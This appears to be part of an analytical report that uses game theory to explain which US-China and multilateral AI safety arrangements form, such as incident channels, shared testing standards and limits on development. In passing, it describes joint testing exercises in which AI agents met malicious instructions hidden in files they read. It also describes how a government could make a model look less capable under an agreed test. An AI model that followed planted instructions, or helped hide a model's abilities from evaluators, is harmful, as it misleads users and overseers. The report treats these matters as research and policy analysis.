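# Which international AI safety arrangements form, by type of cooperation problem

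## Cooperation problems and their four types

International AI safety arrangements are agreed practices through which states try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They range in strength from a hotline or a joint statement to, in principle, a binding treaty with inspectors. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but as of that autumn no agreement between them limited the development of advanced AI.

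One possible explanation for the difference is that a limit on development would require far more of each side than a hotline does. Another is that some governments are unwilling. Donald Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's preferred term for AI). Scholars of international politics offer a third explanation. Governments that would all gain from acting together can have trouble cooperating for different reasons, and the reason affects whether they reach an agreement and what sort they can reach.

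### The players, and why they need each other

Most of the players are states. Frontier states, whose companies or agencies build the most capable systems, are mainly the United States and China. Even other rich countries are far behind the leader. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* cites a Stanford count in which American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one. Other states can still make rules at home and press for rules abroad. For example, the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026 under co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

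AI companies don't sign treaties, but governments depend on them for information about safety incidents and dangerous capabilities. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires the companies to report these to the government, so the US could have a communication channel with China but little information to share through it. The Chinese government has broad authority over its technology companies but divides oversight of AI among several agencies.

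Harms from AI can cross borders because someone in one country can run a model that a company built in another. The US and Chinese governments both worry about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, as South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reported in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has complained that hackers use "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Each government's safety therefore depends partly on what other governments do, or let their companies do. The political scientist Arthur Stein, in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), treats this kind of interdependence as a precondition for international rules, because a state whose choices affected only itself would have nothing to settle with other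 states.

Protection from a disaster that crosses borders is also, in large part, a public good, meaning that nobody can exclude a state from it and one state's benefit leaves no less for the others. A state that spends nothing on prevention still benefits when its neighbours spend. Aggarwal and Dupont, in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, describe the same problem in the 1980s ozone talks, where governments wanted the ozone layer protected but many would have liked others to give up the chemicals that damaged it. In the AI case, a bargain that suits the two frontier states also may not suit everyone else. Stein makes the general point with companies that fix prices, which solves their own problem but leaves the rest of society worse off.

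### How to read a two-by-two game

Game theory is the standard tool for analyzing situations where the best choice depends on what someone else chooses. For example, two states, A and B, might share a fishing ground. Each can restrain its fleet (cooperate) or let it fish freely (defect). That makes four possible outcomes, which each state ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell below lists A's rank first and B's second.

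| | B restrains its fleet | B fishes freely |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains its fleet** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fishes freely** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Four letters stand for a state's payoffs. T (temptation) is what it gets when it alone defects, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, and S (the "sucker's" payoff) when it alone cooperates. In the fishing-ground example, T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, so T > R > P > S. These numbers are only rankings, so an outcome ranked 4 is better than one ranked 2, but not necessarily twice as good.

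We can work out what the two states will do by finding each one's best reply to each choice the other could make. If B restrains its fleet, A gets 3 by restraining its own and 4 by fishing freely, so it fishes freely. If B fishes freely, A gets 1 by restraining its fleet and 2 by fishing freely, so it again fishes freely. B reasons the same way, so both fish freely and end up with their third choice. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If A restrained its fleet while B kept fishing freely, A would drop from 2 to 1. Both states would prefer joint restraint, but it is not an equilibrium because either could move from 3 to 4 by fishing freely.

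Game theorists call this structure the prisoners' dilemma, after two suspects whom a prosecutor questions in separate rooms. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get lighter sentences if both kept silent than if both confessed.

The type of cooperation problem depends on how states rank the possible outcomes, and that ranking is easy to get wrong. Stein argues that in an ordinary overfishing problem, each state would rather join in emptying the sea than hold back its own boats while others take the last fish, so mutual overfishing is not its worst outcome. If both states did rank mutual overfishing last, they would be playing chicken, a game in which each hopes the other will give way.

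Suppose instead that both states value a healthy stock so highly that they prefer joint restraint to fishing freely while the other holds back. R becomes 4 and T becomes 3. Joint restraint is now an equilibrium, since neither state gains by leaving it. But the free-for-all is also an equilibrium, because a state that restrains its fleet alone still sees its payoff fall from 2 to 1. Cooperation can therefore still fail if the states doubt each other enough, even though neither wants to cheat the other.

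These small models leave a lot out. Aggarwal and Dupont assume that each player knows the other's preferences but cannot observe its choice, and that no player can bind another by contract. Real governments often know less about each other's preferences and see more of each other's conduct. Both differences matter a good deal for AI, because a government's aims may be unclear and its data centres are large and hard to hide.

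### Regimes and other arrangements

A *regime* is the set of principles, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge in one issue area, such as trade or arms control. Stein uses a stricter definition, under which a regime exists only where a pattern of behaviour results from joint rather than independent decisions. An arms race has a pattern, since each side responds to the other's last move, but it is not a regime because each side decides alone. A treaty under which two rivals build up to agreed ceilings is a regime, even though their arsenals keep growing. Stein does not count even the United Nations as a regime, arguing that membership alone does not constrain what a state decides.

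*Arrangement* is the broader term and covers any agreed practice between states, even if it barely constrains them. AI diplomacy needs this term because counting only regimes in Stein's sense would leave very little to explain. In November 2026, for instance, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Treating every communiqué as a success would make cooperation look easier than it is, so the analysis has to consider how strong an arrangement is as well as whether it exists.

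### From two dilemmas to four types

Stein first published his argument in 1982 to explain why governments kept building international rules, which neither realists nor liberals had made clear. Realists, who see international politics as a contest among self-interested states, thought that institutions changed nothing. Liberal scholars of international relations thought that self-interest would produce mutually useful exchange without institutions. Stein argued that self-interest itself sometimes gives states a reason to stop deciding alone, and he identified two situations where it does.

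In what Stein calls a dilemma of common interests, states that decide separately end up with an outcome they all like less than another they could have reached, as on the fishing ground. They then need **collaboration**, meaning a rule that defines cheating and a way for each party to detect it immediately. Stein's example is the SALT agreements on nuclear arms between the United States and the Soviet Union.

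A dilemma of common aversions has more than one acceptable outcome and at least one that everyone wants to avoid. States then need **coordination**, and a convention is often enough to achieve it. For example, under international aviation rules, a pilot and a controller who share no other language can always use English. Neither has any reason to break this rule, because whoever breaks it suffers.

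According to Stein, Duncan Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) restated and extended many of these points. The article argues against treating every failure to cooperate as a prisoners' dilemma. A government that mistakes a dispute over standards for a cheating problem will focus on inspections when it needs a compromise. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will end up with an agreement that lacks the inspections it needs.

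In *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, Lisa Martin (1992) added assurance and suasion to Stein's two types, making four, and asked when multilateral institutions suit each. In this literature, "multilateral" means more than involving three or more states. Ruggie, in *Multilateralism*, reserves the word for cooperation based on general principles of conduct, the best known of which is the rule against discriminating among trading partners.

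Martin argued that multilateralism can be a feasible and efficient solution to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems. Ruggie's definition suggests one reason. States that share a convention lose nothing by offering it to everyone on the same terms, but a duty to treat all members alike makes it awkward to punish only the one that cheats. Within these limits, Martin expects powerful states to choose the institutions that serve them, and to find multilateral ones more attractive the more they value the future.

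In an **assurance** problem, each party likes joint cooperation best but will cooperate only if it is confident that the other will. Stein thought that this needed no regime, since parties that know each other's preferences will converge on the outcome they both want. He added in a footnote that states might set up "assurance regimes" solely to provide that knowledge. This exception is important because rivals seldom know each other's preferences.

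In a **suasion** problem, one party will cooperate regardless, while the other does better by staying out unless someone pays or pressures it to join. Aggarwal and Dupont use Martin's example of COCOM, the Western committee that controlled technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The United States wanted controls whatever its allies did, but European governments could sell to the East without upsetting the balance of power, so the United States had to persuade them to cooperate.

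The four types differ in how many equilibria they have and how the parties view them. A coordination game has two, which the players rank differently. An assurance game also has two, but everyone agrees which is better. Collaboration has one equilibrium, which both sides like less than joint restraint. Suasion also has one, which suits the reluctant party but leaves the willing party to bear the burden.

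| Type | What can go wrong | Institution that Martin's logic predicts | Candidate in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | States adopt rules that do not fit together, or each holds out for its own | A convention open to all on equal terms, with little policing | Common methods for testing models before release |
| Assurance | Each would act but fears acting alone | Regular exchange of information about conduct and intentions | The US-China incident channel |
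| Collaboration | Each gains by breaking the rule while the other keeps it | A precise rule, with monitoring and penalties aimed at the violator | A limit on developing the most capable systems |
| Suasion | One state bears the cost while another stays out and benefits | A bargain in which the willing party pays or presses the reluctant one | Other states' support for US controls on advanced chips |

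The entries in the last column are guesses about preferences. The incident channel could also go under coordination, because the two governments must settle what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Common testing methods are so far only an intention. Bessent said in November that Washington and Beijing mean to share good practice in evaluating new models before deployment, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The Straits Times reported that the US Commerce Department moved the same month to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Such controls presumably work better when the countries that host the data centres cooperate.

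All four types assume, as Stein makes explicit, that states care about how well they do themselves and not only about finishing ahead of a rival. Suppose instead that they cared only about their margin over the rival. If we treat the ranks in the fishing example as amounts, A's margin over B is 0 when both restrain their fleets (3 − 3) or neither does (2 − 2), +3 when only A fishes freely, and −3 when only A holds back. A would still fish freely whatever B did, but it would not regret the result, because joint restraint would leave its margin unchanged. Since no change of outcome could benefit both states, they would have no basis for a regime.

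Berkowitz recalls that Trump has said the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China. The conduct of both governments suggests that they do not apply that standard to everything; if they did, the four types would be of no use. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he defended tighter limits on chips. This fits Stein's expectation that two states will share rules on one subject and remain at odds over another.

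### The claim to test

According to this literature, the type of problem affects both whether an arrangement forms and what form it takes. Other things equal, states should find it easier to settle on a convention or reassure a willing partner than to sustain a rule that each of them gains by breaking, and a reluctant party should join only if someone offers it something or threatens it. Monitoring and penalties should appear where states can gain by cheating and be weak or absent elsewhere.

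The prediction about form would be in doubt if states kept a limit on AI development for years with no way of checking on each other. The prediction about formation would be in doubt if they signed and kept such limits but failed to agree on common tests.

Governments do not publish how they rank possible outcomes, so a fair test has to infer what each one wanted from evidence other than whether an agreement formed. This evidence includes what the government said and spent before any agreement was on offer, and what it stood to gain by breaking one. Without it, the reasoning can become circular, because an analyst could classify the problem as one of collaboration since no limit on development exists, then cite the missing limit as proof that collaboration is hard. Aggarwal and Dupont report a similar, long-standing criticism that users of game theory prefer neat models to realistic ones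 and neglect to test them.

The contrast between the channel and the missing limit has a second weakness as evidence, because the two differ greatly in depth as well as type. Depth means how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A theory that shallow agreements form and deep ones do not would predict the same outcomes without referring to type. Cases in which type and depth point to different outcomes are better evidence, such as a coordination rule that would be very burdensome for one side to adopt, or a modest promise that each side could gain from secretly breaking.

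## Coordination: settling on one of several acceptable rules

Suppose two states want to accept each other's safety tests, so that a company whose AI model passes at home can sell it in the other country without retesting. Laboratories in state 1 already use test standard A, and those in state 2 use standard B. Each government would like the other to switch, but both prefer a shared standard to two separate ones.

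| | State 2 chooses A | State 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 chooses A** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **State 1 chooses B** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

These payoffs are amounts, unlike the rankings in the fishing example, because part of the analysis depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

If state 2 chooses A, state 1 gets 4 by choosing A and only 1 by choosing B. If state 2 chooses B, state 1 also does better by matching, getting 3 rather than 1. State 2 likewise does better by matching state 1, so the game has two stable outcomes: both choose A, or both choose B. State 1 prefers the first and state 2 the second, but both prefer either outcome to a mismatch.

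Reaching either equilibrium is hard when the governments must choose at the same moment and neither can predict the other. The game also has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each state picks at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. Let p be the probability that state 1 chooses A. State 2 then expects 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from choosing A, and 1p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p from choosing B. These are equal when p = 3/5. By the same reasoning, state 2 chooses A with probability 2/5.

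The states mismatch if state 1 picks A while state 2 picks B (3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25) or the reverse (2/5 × 2/5 = 4/25). This happens 13/25, or 52%, of the time. Each state's expected payoff is 2.2, less than the 3 it would have got by giving way at the start.

Two states can coordinate badly on a technical standard even though both want to agree and neither wants to cheat. Talking helps a great deal. If they toss one coin and both adopt the winning standard, each has an expected payoff of 3.5, though governments don't really draw lots over technical standards. They could also split the difference by using A for some kinds of test and B for others. Some pairs of standards are too different to combine, and either state may then hold out in the hope that the other will give in first.

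### Focal points, and why a settled standard holds

Parties who can't communicate can sometimes still choose the same option. The economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place. A majority chose Grand Central Station. Many other places would have worked as well, but each person expected the other to think of Grand Central. Schelling called this kind of solution a *focal point*. In technical work, the focal point is often whichever document already exists.

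Once both states use standard A, it needs little policing. State 2 would have preferred B, but if it switches alone, its payoff falls from 3 to 1. It also gains nothing by switching in secret, since the benefit comes from matching. It can still campaign openly for both states to move to B. We should therefore expect trouble over a settled standard to come from attempts to renegotiate it.

### Who gets the standard it prefers

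A state usually prefers the standard that its own firms already follow, because they avoid the cost of switching and may gain an advantage over foreign competitors. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that the contest between such preferences was what mattered in international communications. Research on regimes had concentrated on market failures, which states can repair with better knowledge and institutions. But more knowledge cannot settle a choice between (4, 3) and (3, 4), because both outcomes lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no party can gain unless another loses. Krasner claimed that the distribution of national power determines which one states end up with.

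He compared four cases. No regime formed in radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles. A country with a strong transmitter or a satellite could go ahead without its neighbours' consent. States did create regimes for telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies, where no country could settle the matter alone. Two countries that broadcast on the same frequency, for example, interfere with each other's signals. But the principles and rules of these regimes changed as national power changed.

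Changing one number in the standards game gives a similar result. If state 1's home market is so large that it still gets 3.5 from a mismatch, it prefers using A alone to joining state 2 on B, which gives it 3. It therefore chooses A whatever state 2 does. State 2 still gets only 1 from a mismatch, so it also chooses A and gets 3, without any threat from state 1. The two states then share a standard but have no regime in Stein's strict sense, because state 2 adapted to a decision that state 1 made alone.

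Evidence from standards bodies supports part of this argument. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that both states and companies tend to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests. A World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to stop them favouring their own producers. Bucknall and colleagues write that this requirement has let Chinese actors justify imposing International Telecommunication Union standards on foreign companies in China, even though Chinese actors had largely pushed those standards through and benefited from them. But they call such misuse the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well. This fits the game, where even the state that loses the contest gets 3 instead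 of 1.

### The institutes' network and its joint tests

Ten government bodies do much of the work on common methods for testing AI. They launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and its mission statement (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, but not China.

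The Network has published three joint testing exercises. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first, in November 2024, as a proof of concept. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one openly available model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three existing benchmarks. The main lesson for Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, was that the members needed to align their methods.

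The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and the safety of chatbot answers in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on the language part. Singapore put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models, and another AI model scored the answers before people checked them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that the automated scorer disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. A country that relied on automated scoring could therefore reach a different verdict from one that used human reviewers, even if both ran the same test on the same model.

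The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest so far. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless requests that exposed the agent to a malicious instruction, for example one hidden in a file it had to read. Human reviewers and two other AI models then judged whether the agent had behaved safely.

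One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. The AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact scores, because each result comes from a single run and two percentage points amount to about three tasks. They were more interested in what had made the test hard to run consistently.

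Many of these difficulties are almost purely coordination problems. For example, a test's designers have to decide whether it is safe for an agent to send someone's personal data to a doctor without making it anonymous. An agent that sends the data passes if they classify the request as harmless and fails if they classify it as malicious. Similarly, some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The human reviewers failed them for partly complying, while some of the AI judges passed them because they had not finished. There may be good arguments for either rule, but two institutes that use different rules will report different pass rates for identical behaviour.

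Adan and colleagues coded the role of every institute in all three exercises and found that Singapore and the UK had led each time. On Krasner's argument, the United States should have had the most say over these methods, but it was one of the leaders only in the first exercise, gave some input to the second and took no part in the third. The leading institutes also ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored them within its own framework. Canada is wealthy but also has no record of running a model in any exercise, so national wealth doesn't explain the pattern (though the published reports may cover the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's). In these exercises, influence seems to have gone to the institutes that had testing software ready and were willing to do the work.

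The US did better on written guidance. In July 2026, as members met in Seoul, the Network completed its first best-practice document, which advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. NAAIMES (2026) says the document builds on existing ones, "most notably" NIST AI 800-2, a publication of the US standards agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Network's American member, is part of that agency. In February, CAISI (2026) wrote that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts, and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

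That is an interested party's account of its own influence. A finished draft would also have been a natural focal point no matter who wrote it. The effects of power and focal points are hard to separate here, because a country with a large budget and most of the leading companies is more likely to have the first draft.

Even among friendly governments, the convention is far from settled. After the December 2025 talks in San Diego, UK AISI reported that participants had not agreed on how flexible the templates for evaluators' reports should be, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) found that outside evaluators were still working without a uniform set of rules. Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR it was "very difficult" to learn much from the results about behaviour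 outside the test. The game leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that A and B both work, so that agreeing on either is a success. Institutes that settled early on a poor test could compare their results perfectly and might still learn little about what a model will do.

### Shared terms and shared evidence

Formal standards bodies work on the same kind of problem with a wider membership. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) run a joint committee on AI. One of its standards, ISO/IEC 22989, defines common terms, which take little effort for each country to adopt and become more useful as more countries use them. Another, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses. Meeting this standard takes real work, and companies can hire auditors to certify that they meet it.

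Some terms that governments need for AI safety have no agreed definition yet. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that there was little consensus on what counts as a safety framework, and recommends that the Network work towards agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could also agree on what an "AI incident" is, so that their systems for recording incidents are compatible. The US and China will need such a definition for their new channel.

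The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research to give governments a common account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses, much as these standards provide common terms. Britain's science ministry led the work. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and a full one in 2025. Bucknall and colleagues describe the interim report as a joint effort by the EU, the UN and 30 countries, including the US and China.

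A government can accept this account without promising to do anything, which helps explain why rivals could both take part. The account could make later agreements easier by giving negotiators a common starting point, but it could also show them that they want different things. Bucknall and colleagues add that political pressure might distort such reviews in favour of national interests, and a report that one side saw as the other's propaganda would no longer be a focal point.

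### What rivals can work on without helping each other too much

The Network's members are mostly allies. The US and China have an additional worry, which is that work on safety could strengthen the other side. Bucknall and colleagues identify four such risks in technical cooperation between rivals:

- The work could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more capable.
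- It could help one rival catch up with or overtake the other.
- It could expose secrets on related subjects, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They then judge how far these risks arise in four areas of work. (They use "coordination" to mean pursuing agreed goals separately and in parallel, so their use of the word doesn't match the game above.)

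| Area | Suitability for rivals | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Better | They check claims that a party has already made, so each side can limit what the other learns |
| Protocols and best practices | Better | They write down what everyone already knows, and nobody needs access to anyone else's systems |
| Shared infrastructure | Worse | Computing power has many uses, some of them harmful, and a partner could tamper with it |
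| Evaluations | Worse | Methods that draw out a model's full abilities can also improve it, and some tests need secret knowledge |

Bucknall and colleagues reason that verification can, perhaps surprisingly, be less intrusive than evaluation, because it confirms or refutes a particular statement, while an evaluation looks for facts nobody knew. For example, the Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Verification still has risks, because an inspector who checks how many chips are in a data centre may also see how its security works, and a state could build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find such flaws.

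This is all expert judgment about risks. Bucknall and colleagues did not aim to measure the benefits in each area, and they don't say that rivals should avoid the two harder ones. Their assessment also depends on what the rivals discuss. Discussing whether models produce biased answers would reveal little, but discussing how to get the best hacking performance out of a model could help both sides build models that are better at hacking. The exchange of good practice on evaluation that Washington and Beijing have announced could include either kind of discussion.

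Verification mechanisms also belong only partly in a discussion of coordination, because two states need one only if either might cheat. They may still face a coordination problem when choosing a mechanism, since each wants one that it trusts and that works with its own equipment.

### When a standard is expensive to meet

In the cases so far, states gain from a standard simply by adopting the same one as others. Some safety standards are different, because meeting them is costly and a state can falsely claim to meet them.

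Suppose two states have adopted the same testing standard. Each gains 2 when the other accepts its certificates. A state that tests its models seriously lowers its own payoff by 2, but its tests make both states safer, which is worth 1.5 to each. A state can also adopt the standard in name only, by issuing certificates without serious testing, and for now nobody can tell the difference. If both test seriously, each gets 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 3. The other cells are calculated the same way.

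| | State 2 tests in earnest | State 2 adopts in name only |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 tests in earnest** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **State 1 adopts in name only** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

The states have agreed on a standard but still have a collaboration problem. This is the fishing-ground game again, with T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1.5. Each state does better by faking, whatever the other does, so both fake and get 2 rather than the 3 they would get if neither did.

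The collaboration problem arises only when earnest testing costs between 1.5 and 3. If it cost less, each state would test for its own protection. If it cost more, both would prefer that both fake their certificates than that both test in earnest. The problem also depends on fakes going undetected. If each state could spot a fake certificate and refuse it, a state that faked while the other tested in earnest would get 1.5 instead of 3.5, and would do better to test properly.

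Parts of the same document can involve different types of cooperation problem. Definitions, translation rules and scoring categories are coordination problems. Duties to test thoroughly, report embarrassing incidents or protect a model from theft are different because a state can gain by cutting corners on them. The same distinction will apply to the UN's proposed risk management framework.

The third joint exercise suggests how hard it could be to catch a state that cuts corners. In the UK-led cybersecurity part, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Seah and colleagues think these faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. They also warn that an evaluator who stops a more capable model too early could miss some of its abilities. These problems were unintentional and arose in a cooperative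 project, but a government that wanted its companies' models to look harmless could produce the same effect on purpose while following the agreed test exactly. Another government that saw only the scores would struggle to tell.

Publishing the full record of each test would help only partly. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute has argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details such as test questions on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Withholding these is sensible, since they could help someone carry out an attack. But the exceptions also cover some of the most dangerous abilities, where a state may have the most to gain by hiding a weak test.

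## Assurance: wanting joint restraint but doubting the other side

A government gains by cheating if it has a weak test to hide. Two governments can also fail to cooperate when neither would gain by cheating, because each fears being the only one to hold back. Game theorists call this the *stag hunt*, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Several hunters surround a deer and will catch it if everyone stays in place. A hunter who sees a hare can run and catch it alone, but then the deer escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the deer to a hare, so the only good reason to leave is a suspicion that someone else is about to leave.

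Suppose two states both have AI agents that can break into computer systems, and each must decide whether to hold back its riskiest agents until it can control them. Both fear an accident, so both prefer joint restraint to any other outcome. The payoffs measure how much each state values each outcome.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
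| **State 1 goes ahead** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this version of the fishing ground example, both states value a healthy stock most. Joint restraint is stable, but so is the outcome where neither holds back.

### How much confidence a state needs

Let p be the probability, in state 1's judgment, that state 2 will hold back. State 1 expects pR + (1 − p)S from holding back and pT + (1 − p)P from going ahead. Holding back is better when

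p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is the advantage of holding back alongside a partner that does the same, multiplied by the chance of having such a partner. The right side is the loss from holding back alone, multiplied by the chance of that. The two are equal at

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)),

so a state holds back only if its confidence is above p*. With R, T, P and S at 4, 3, 2 and 1, p* is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. If each state thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will hold back, both go ahead and get 2, though both could have had 4.

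| What changes | R, T, P, S | p* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 |
| Joint restraint becomes more valuable | 10, 3, 2, 1 | 1/8 |
| Holding back alone becomes disastrous | 4, 3, 2, −5 | 7/8 |
| Going ahead becomes riskier for whoever does it | 4, 2, 1.5, 1 | 1/5 |

When joint restraint is worth 10, a state should restrain itself even if the other state probably won't. Governments could raise this payoff (R) by attaching benefits to restraint, such as access to each other's markets for models that have passed a test.

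Lowering S to −5 has the opposite effect. A state might fear that if it holds back alone, its rival will use the time to build something it can't match. It will then hold back only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too. Governments can reduce this fear by starting with small, reversible steps and by arranging to find out quickly if the other side has gone ahead.

A frightening accident or demonstration could lower T and P by making going ahead look less attractive whatever the other side does. Each government would then need less trust in the other before holding back itself, even though neither has become more trustworthy.

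The temptation to go ahead alone also matters. As T approaches R, p* approaches 1. Once T is greater than R, no amount of confidence is enough and the states have a collaboration problem. (Analysts disagree about which side of that line the AI race as a whole falls on.)

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that cooperation becomes more likely if the gains from it rise, if being exploited does less harm, if exploiting the other side brings less, if mutual defection does more harm, or if each side thinks the other is more likely to cooperate. The first four change R, S, T and P, and the last changes p.

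Jervis also explained why states that mean no harm can remain suspicious of each other. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem known as the *security dilemma*. The others arm in response, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

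AI systems that find flaws in software are hard to classify in this way. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, which many in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that the US Treasury responded by working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed their vulnerabilities. The same ability to find flaws could help an attacker get into a Chinese bank. A Chinese official who knew only that the United States had such a model couldn't tell whether it intended to use the model for defense or attack.

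### Why talk works with a willing partner and fails with a pretender

*Cheap talk* is communication that doesn't bind anyone or directly change the payoffs. It can still help in a stag hunt. Suppose two willing states each see a 40% chance that the other will hold back, and a meeting raises both estimates to 60%. Each now expects 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 from holding back and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 from going ahead, so both hold back. If each believes the other's promise, neither has a reason to break its own.

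Talk between willing parties can help, but it doesn't guarantee joint restraint. In the table above, a state that goes ahead gets 3 if the other holds back and only 2 if it doesn't. Even a nervous state that has already decided to go ahead would therefore like the other to believe its promise to hold back, a difficulty the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990.

Talk is much less useful when one side may be only pretending to be willing. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Suppose state 2 might be a pretender, with T = 4 and R = 3, which will go ahead whatever happens. If its promise persuades state 1 to hold back, the pretender gets 4 instead of 2, so it makes the same promise a willing state would. State 1 therefore can't use the promise to tell which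 kind of state it faces. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that state 2 is willing, talk can raise p to 60% at most, which is enough for state 1 to hold back if p* is 1/2 but not if p* is 7/8.

Kydd's answer is a *costly signal*, a gesture that a willing state would make and a pretender would not. If the gesture lowers a willing state's payoff by 1 and brings joint restraint, that state ends up with 4 − 1 = 3, which is better than the 2 it gets when both go ahead. If it lowers the pretender's payoff by 3, the pretender ends up with 4 − 3 = 1 and does better without it. State 1 would learn nothing from a gesture that lowered the payoff by 1 for both, since both would make it. Inspections could plausibly create the difference, because they do relatively little harm to a state that has stopped the work it promised to stop, and a great deal to one that hasn't.

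Kydd uses this idea to explain the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would probably not have done that, and Western governments gradually came to trust him. On AI safety, the US and China have so far mostly talked rather than taken steps of this kind.

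### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The first high-level US-China talks on the dangers of AI took place in November 2023 in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. The two governments agreed to hold formal talks.

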